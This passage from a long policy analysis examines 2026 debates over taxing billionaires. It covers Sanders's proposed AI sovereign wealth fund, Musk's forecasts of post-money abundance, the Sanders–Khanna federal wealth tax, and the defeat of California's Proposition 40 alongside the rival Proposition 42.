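Owning half of every competitor could also weaken competition. The American Action Forum compares the plan with one person serving as a director of two rival companies, which federal law bans. The bill forbids the commission from using its votes to coordinate competitors, but the fund's directors at each company would have the same list of goals. It would be hard to tell whether two companies had made similar decisions independently.

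### What Alaska's fund pays

Alaska's oil fund is the main American precedent for Sanders's plan, although the state has paid its dividends without taking over the oil companies. Sanders's findings list the recent payments:

| Year | Dividend per person |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 |

Alaska's dividend fell by 70% in three years, so it has been too unpredictable to replace a wage. According to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, Alaska's fund is worth over $89 billion, or about $120,000 for each of the state's roughly 740,000 residents. Sanders's own fund would start with about $21,000 per American, a sixth as much, but he is promising about the same payment as Alaska's in 2025.

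Alaska paid so little because its legislature spends most of the yearly withdrawal on public services. Sanders's bill would give Congress the same choice between public services and direct payments. His $1,000 figure is therefore closer to a maximum than a forecast, at least until the companies grow.

DeHaven thinks Alaska and Norway are poor precedents because those governments financed their funds with money from resources they already owned or controlled. Sanders replies in effect that AI is a public resource too. Even if he is right, his fund would carry different risks from Alaska's, because it would begin with only AI shares, while Alaska spreads its money across many kinds of investment.

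### Musk's forecasts from July to December

In July, Musk went further, telling The Economist that AI and robots would produce so much by 2036 that money would no longer matter. "What do you want money for? You want money for goods and services," he said, according to *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The investor Vinod Khosla, who also expects AI to create great abundance, answered that this would happen "only if the politics permits". In a 2024 essay he had warned that a small elite could thrive while everyone else faced economic instability. Khosla proposes a universal basic income, which would need the political decisions about funding that Musk had left out.

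Musk's own forecast also makes those decisions more urgent. If money stops mattering in 2036, the checks would be useful only before then, while people still have to pay rent and the government still has to fund them.

On 29 September Musk spoke beside Trump at the White House and again predicted an "age of abundance" with a universal high income. He said everyone would have better medical care than he did. When a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job," Musk replied that "jobs have always changed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*), and gave the example of bank clerks who once calculated interest by hand.

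Hilotin (2026), in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an 'age of abundance' for everyone*, reported that Musk expected AI to increase demand for human labour. That is hard to reconcile with his April post, in which he proposed checks as the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He could still want the checks as a way to share the new wealth, but people with well-paid jobs would need them less.

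By December, Musk was again talking about the end of money. He told the podcaster Tim Pool that automation and humanoid robots might make the traditional monetary system obsolete within a decade, according to Prifti (2026), in *Οι προβλέψεις του Έλον Μασκ για την εποικισμό του Άρη*. Reports of his statements since April still gave no amount or starting date for the checks, and no tax to fund them.

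## The billionaire tax from June to December 2026

Musk's net worth passed $1 trillion on 12 June 2026, when SpaceX listed its shares, and Khanna, Sanders and Warren renewed their calls for a wealth tax. A 5% tax on $1 trillion would be $50 billion, up from the $42 billion that Sanders and Khanna calculated in March. California voters rejected a one-time version of the tax in November.

### Could a tax on Musk pay for child care?

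Khanna claimed that a one-time 5% tax on Musk could fund child care for every family. He and Sanders estimate that Khanna's bill, which would limit families' child care costs to 7% of their income, would cost $700 billion over ten years, or about $70 billion a year. At that rate, the $50 billion from the tax would last less than nine months, and families would still pay part of their child care costs.

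Free care would cost more. The United States has about 18 million children under five, so $50 billion comes to roughly $2,800 per child, while a full-time place commonly costs more than $10,000 a year. The claim is closer to the truth for the annual tax in Khanna's bill. Musk alone would cover about 70% of the yearly cost of the 7% limit if his fortune held its value and he paid the tax in full.

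### An insult and a demand for a gift

Musk called Khanna an "evil liar" as the argument went on. The accusation doesn't answer Khanna's April question about who would pay for the checks, which didn't depend on his figures being right.

The investor David Friedberg demanded that Khanna voluntarily give up 5% of a family fortune estimated at $200 million. That would be $10 million, enough for about 3,300 of the $3,000 checks. The Treasury accepts donations, so Khanna could do this without an act of Congress.

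A gift would show that Khanna was willing to bear a cost himself, but not whether a wealth tax works. The hard problems with such a tax are valuing assets, stopping avoidance and predicting how owners react, and none of these arises when one person makes a donation. Refusing to give wouldn't make Khanna a hypocrite. One family's $10 million changes almost nothing, while a tax on every billionaire could raise hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so someone can consistently support the tax and decline to pay alone. The same defence is open to Musk, because Khanna had asked him about a tax and he could support one without first making a donation.

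Friedberg's complaint is stronger as a criticism of the bill's design. The Sanders–Khanna bill has a $1 billion threshold, so Khanna's family would pay nothing, and people are entitled to be suspicious of a politician who taxes only those richer than himself.

### A threshold of $50 million

In July, Khanna argued that a wealth tax should apply to fortunes above $50 million. At the 2% rate Warren has proposed for fortunes of that size, a family worth $200 million would owe $3 million a year on the $150 million above the threshold. This is a better answer to Friedberg than a one-time gift.

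Khanna's opponents took the lower threshold as an admission of the tax's true scope, as in Welborn's (2026) *Ro Khanna Says The Quiet Part Out Loud About His ‘Billionaire’ Tax*, a commentary for the conservative site Hot Air. But the bill Khanna introduced in March applies only above $1 billion, and Warren had openly proposed a $50 million threshold for years. Critics do have grounds to say the tax might extend beyond billionaires, since one of its two sponsors now wanted it to. Even then it would reach only about 260,000 households, or 0.2% of the total.

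The lower threshold would cover more taxpayers and make the tax harder to enforce. Under the March bill's requirement to audit at least half of those who owe the tax, the IRS would have to conduct 130,000 audits a year instead of about 470. Saez and Zucman's low estimate of avoidance and evasion would not necessarily apply to the larger group.

### Lending to founders who are rich on paper

In August, Khanna quarrelled with the investor Mark Cuban over lending money to founders who are rich only on paper. Khanna had acknowledged in January that such founders can struggle to pay a wealth tax in cash.

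A founder who owns $2 billion of shares in a private company and has almost no cash would owe $100 million under a 5% tax. The government could lend her that amount, with the shares as security, and she would repay it with interest when she sold shares or the company went public. The Treasury would at first hold a loan instead of cash, so it would have to borrow to spend the tax straight away on checks.

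One such loan is manageable, but she would need a new one every year if the tax were annual. The loan counts as a debt and reduces her net worth to $1.9 billion, so her next bill would be $95 million. If the shares stayed at $2 billion for ten years, her loans would total about $800 million before interest.

The loan's terms would matter most if the company failed. If the founder were personally liable, she could owe hundreds of millions of dollars in tax on wealth that no longer existed. If the government could claim only the shares, the public would take the loss, and founders of the riskiest companies would have the most reason to borrow. A low interest rate would also tempt billionaires who could easily pay in cash to borrow and invest that cash elsewhere. The government could avoid the debt by accepting shares as payment, much as in Sanders's stock levy, but it would then own part of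 the company.

Musk would have little need to borrow to pay the tax, because SpaceX and Tesla shares both now trade on the stock market and he could sell some. Selling them would reduce his control of the companies.

### What Proposition 40 would have done

Proposition 40 was a California ballot measure for a one-time 5% tax on the state's billionaires. The union SEIU-United Healthcare Workers West sponsored it, largely to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. Musk lives in Texas and would have owed nothing.

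The tax would have applied to people who lived in California on 1 January 2026 and were worth more than $1 billion, wherever in the world they kept their assets. According to the California Secretary of State's official voter guide, *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, they would have paid in 2027 or, for an extra charge, over five years. The guide's summary lists businesses, shares, art and intellectual property among the taxable assets. Real estate and most pensions and retirement accounts were exempt.

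Supporters counted about 200 people who would pay the tax. In a post on 5 October, Khanna (2026) cited 250 billionaires worth $2.2 trillion and wrote that they "will be just as rich if they pay a 5% tax". The tax would make them $110 billion poorer, though a fortune growing by 6.5% a year would recover from a single 5% tax in under a year.

| | Proposition 40 | Sanders–Khanna bill |
|---|---|---|
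| Rate | Up to 5%, once | 5% every year |
| Who would pay | Billionaires living in California on 1 January 2026 | All American billionaires |
| Real estate | Exempt | Taxed |
| Just above $1 billion | Tax phases in up to $1.1 billion | Full tax at once |
| Direct payments | None | $3,000 per eligible person, once |

GrowSF's *Proposition 40* (2026), a guide urging a no vote, describes the tax's phase-in. A person worth exactly $1 billion would have owed nothing, and one worth $1.1 billion would have owed $55 million. Between those points, a person with more money before the tax would always have had more after it. The federal Sanders–Khanna bill has a cliff, so a richer person can end up with less than a poorer one after paying the tax.

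The state would have had to spend 90% of the money on health care and the rest on education, food assistance and running the tax. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* adds that the state could have spent at most $22.5 billion a year on health care and $2.5 billion a year on the other programmes. If the tax had raised the $100 billion that the union predicted, the money would have lasted at least four years. The state and federal governments already spend more than $200 billion a year on California's health programmes, so the tax could have added about a tenth to that spending.

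Those rules also explain some of the opposition on the left. California's constitution guarantees schools and community colleges a level of funding when revenue rises, and Proposition 40 exempted its revenue from that guarantee. The California Teachers Association opposed the measure, and opponents claimed it would shortchange schools by $3 billion a year. They were objecting to schools missing out on new money. The exemption itself would not have cut schools' existing funding, but lower income tax revenue might have.

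The tax would have applied to 200 people, but all of the state's roughly 19 million income tax filers would have had to declare whether they were worth more than $1 billion. For nearly all of them, this would have meant ticking a box.

### Would the tax have cost more than it raised?

Opponents mainly argued that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. Anyone resident on 1 January would have owed the wealth tax even after moving away, so nobody could avoid it by leaving during the campaign. But people could have left before that date, or left later because they feared another such tax.

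The Google co-founders Sergey Brin and Larry Page began moving out of California before the residency cutoff. Brin bought a $42 million house on the Nevada side of Lake Tahoe and registered to vote in Nevada in December 2025, according to *California Prop 40 results* (Backus, 2026). Tax experts thought such a move might not be enough to avoid the tax, since a state can argue that someone with a new address still lives in the old place. The California Budget Center expected a court challenge to the residency date and thought the outcome uncertain.

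In October Meta disclosed that Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had committed to remain in California for eight years, barring "material unforeseen circumstances". In return he would get non-voting shares that he could sell to pay the tax without losing control of the company. The arrangement addresses a common objection to a wealth tax, that it forces founders to give up control. Not every founder could copy it, because a company's board has to agree and the new shares dilute other shareholders' stakes.

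Estimates of the effect on the state budget were far apart. Newsweek's *California voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026) compares three of them:

| Estimate | Money from the tax | Effect on income tax |
|---|---|---|
| National Bureau of Economic Research paper, co-written by one of the measure's drafters | About $100 billion | Billionaires pay only $3.2 billion a year in total |
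| State's non-partisan Legislative Analyst | Tens of billions | Possible loss of less than $1 billion a year |
| Hoover Institution paper | About $30 billion | Losses large enough to leave the state $38.9 billion worse off |

The Hoover estimate is right only if the state loses income tax worth about $69 billion today. If the drafter's figure of $3.2 billion a year is correct, that is more than 21 years of income tax from all of California's billionaires. At $1 billion a year, the top of the Legislative Analyst's range, losing that much would take 69 years. The Hoover estimate therefore requires billionaires to pay much more income tax than the drafter found, or a large share of them to leave for good. The $3.2 billion, however, excludes tax from employees and businesses that might follow them.

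Hoover's lower revenue figure is easier to believe. Its researchers concluded that nearly 30% of the tax base had already left, and the Legislative Analyst also expected less revenue than the union did. If Hoover's researchers are right, the measure's failure may have left the state worse off than if it had passed or never been proposed, because the state would lose income tax from the people who left without collecting any wealth tax. Some of them may return now that the measure has failed.

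The Sanders–Khanna bill would be much less exposed to this problem because of its 60% charge on people who give up their citizenship.

### Newsom against Khanna

Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat who was considering a 2028 presidential run, was one of the measure's earliest opponents. In June the union offered to cut the tax from 5% to 2%, but his office said the proposal was still fundamentally flawed. TIME (2026) reported that the two sides missed the 25 June deadline for withdrawing the measure, so it went to the voters.

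Newsom instead proposed a federal minimum tax on people worth at least $100 million. He called Sanders's focus on inequality "spot-on" but said they "fundamentally disagree" on the state tax. Favouring a national tax while opposing a state one is coherent, because leaving a state is much easier than leaving the country. Khanna was not persuaded and accused Newsom of being a "cheerleader for the billionaire class", according to *Khanna Lays Into Gavin Newsom’s Tax Proposal, Setting Up 2028 Battle Lines* (Bramwell, 2026).

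Newsom's position became harder to defend in October, when he endorsed Proposition 42, a rival measure that opponents of the billionaire tax had put on the ballot to ban new state taxes on financial assets and other personal property. *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026) points out that many Democratic leaders had said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how Proposition 40 was written. Proposition 42 would prevent them from passing a better-written tax on assets.

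Khanna responded on 15 October by asking in a post, "Are we going to be New Deal Democrats or donor class Democrats?" He also called Proposition 40 "the most important ballot initiative in America" and wrote that a 5% tax on the country's 989 billionaires "would raise $4 trillion" (Khanna, 2026). That is roughly the sponsors' ten-year estimate for an annual tax. A one-time tax like Proposition 40 would raise about $440 billion nationally before any avoidance or evasion, so readers who assumed the two taxes were alike would have overestimated the one-time tax's revenue by a factor of nine.

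### The money and the vote

Billionaires spent $378 million against the tax, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). One committee, Building a Better California, raised more than $333 million to fight Proposition 40 and support rival measures. Brin gave $102 million.

These sums are small compared with the tax. Supporters put Brin's fortune at nearly $300 billion, so he would have owed about $15 billion if California had successfully treated him as a resident. His donations came to 0.7% of that. They would have been worth it financially if they reduced his chance of owing the tax by one percentage point. Any tax that falls heavily on a few people gives them a strong incentive to campaign against it, and an annual 5% federal tax would give them a much stronger one.

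Backers of Proposition 42, including unions for firefighters and police, promoted it as protection for pensions and retirement savings, so much of the advertising did not need to mention billionaires. Yu and colleagues found, however, that billionaires had supplied $159 million of its funding.

Californians voted on Proposition 40 on 3 November. With about 60% of the ballots counted the next day, 55.6% were against the measure. The gap narrowed as counting went on, and the Associated Press declared the measure defeated on 9 November, with 5,789,026 votes against and 5,159,356 in favour, or 52.9% to 47.1%. By 20 November the share against was 52%, according to *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. The state was due to post certified results by 11 December, according to the California Secretary of State's *Election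 Results*.

Voters narrowly approved Proposition 42. On the 9 November count, it had 5,612,642 votes in favour, about 450,000 more than the billionaire tax, Proposition 40. Courts could have blocked Proposition 40 if a conflicting measure had won more votes. A bare majority for Proposition 40 would have been about 5.47 million votes on that count, so it could have passed with fewer votes than Proposition 42 and then been blocked in court.

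### Polling and the words on the ballot

A University of California, Berkeley poll reported in October found 45% of registered voters in favour of Proposition 40, 43% against and 12% undecided. In the final vote, close to 48% supported it. If the poll was accurate and nobody else changed their mind, undecided voters opposed the tax by about three to one. Undecided voters often reject ballot measures, and these voters also saw far more advertising from one side. But the poll's two-point lead could have been sampling error, and not every registered voter votes.

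The ballot measure's official title was "Imposes one-time tax on certain taxpayers", while supporters' signs read "Save Lives. Tax Billionaires." The summary beneath the title said that the tax would apply to people with covered assets worth more than $1 billion, but someone who read only the title would not have learned how few people would pay. A poll that asks about taxing billionaires could therefore overstate how many people would vote for an actual measure, even without a campaign against it.

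Voters were friendlier to other taxes on the rich. Washington State's voters upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's adopted higher rates on high incomes, including 8.4% above $1 million. California's voters extended a higher tax on individual incomes above $371,000 to fund education. These are all income taxes, so the results could mean that people accept taxing the income of the rich but not their wealth. They could equally reflect campaign spending and the positions of party leaders, since opponents spent far less in Washington and Colorado, and prominent Democrats in California campaigned against the billionaire tax.

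### Plans for 2028

Khanna had promised to fight for another wealth tax in 2028 if the measure failed (Bramwell, 2026, *Ro Khanna Vows to Try Again if California Billionaire Tax Fails*). On election night he said "the game is up" and called the election "just the beginning", ABC News reported. The union's president, Dave Regan, also said the union planned to return to the ballot in 2028 unless the state legislature found another way to fund health care.

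Proposition 42 restricts the legislature more than it restricts the union. Lawmakers can no longer pass a tax on financial assets, because the ban is now in the state constitution and only voters can remove it. But Proposition 40 was also a constitutional amendment, so its supporters already needed to win a statewide vote. A single new measure could repeal the ban and impose the tax with a simple majority. The added difficulty would be political, because opponents could tell voters that the measure removed a protection for their savings.

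The tax's supporters need a swing of only two or three percentage points. But Wesley Hussey, a political scientist at California State University, Sacramento, thinks they missed their best chance, because he doesn't expect such a favourable Democratic electorate again soon. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's federation of labour unions, wrote "Thanks for saying so!" to opponents who had said they wanted to tax billionaires in some other way, and invited them to work on state and national proposals.

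### The federal bill runs out of time

Proposition 42 has no effect on federal taxes. The Sanders–Khanna bill, which is federal, will expire if it has not become law by the time the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Sanders and Khanna would then have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where it would start from the beginning with a new number and new cosponsors. They would also need to rewrite the $3,000 rebate, which applies only to 2026.

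Democrats made major gains in November's midterm elections, according to ABC News, so a new version could have more supporters. If Democrats held a Senate majority, they would not need Republican votes there, because a special budget procedure lets a simple majority pass tax bills. They would still need the signature of President Trump, whose term runs until January 2029, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto. Supporters would also have to persuade some Democrats, since Newsom and others prefer a different tax.

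The billionaire tax's realistic chance of becoming law therefore depends on the 2028 presidential election. If a new president signed the same tax into law in 2029, it would first apply to 2030. The government would value fortunes on 31 December of that year and collect the first payments in spring 2031.
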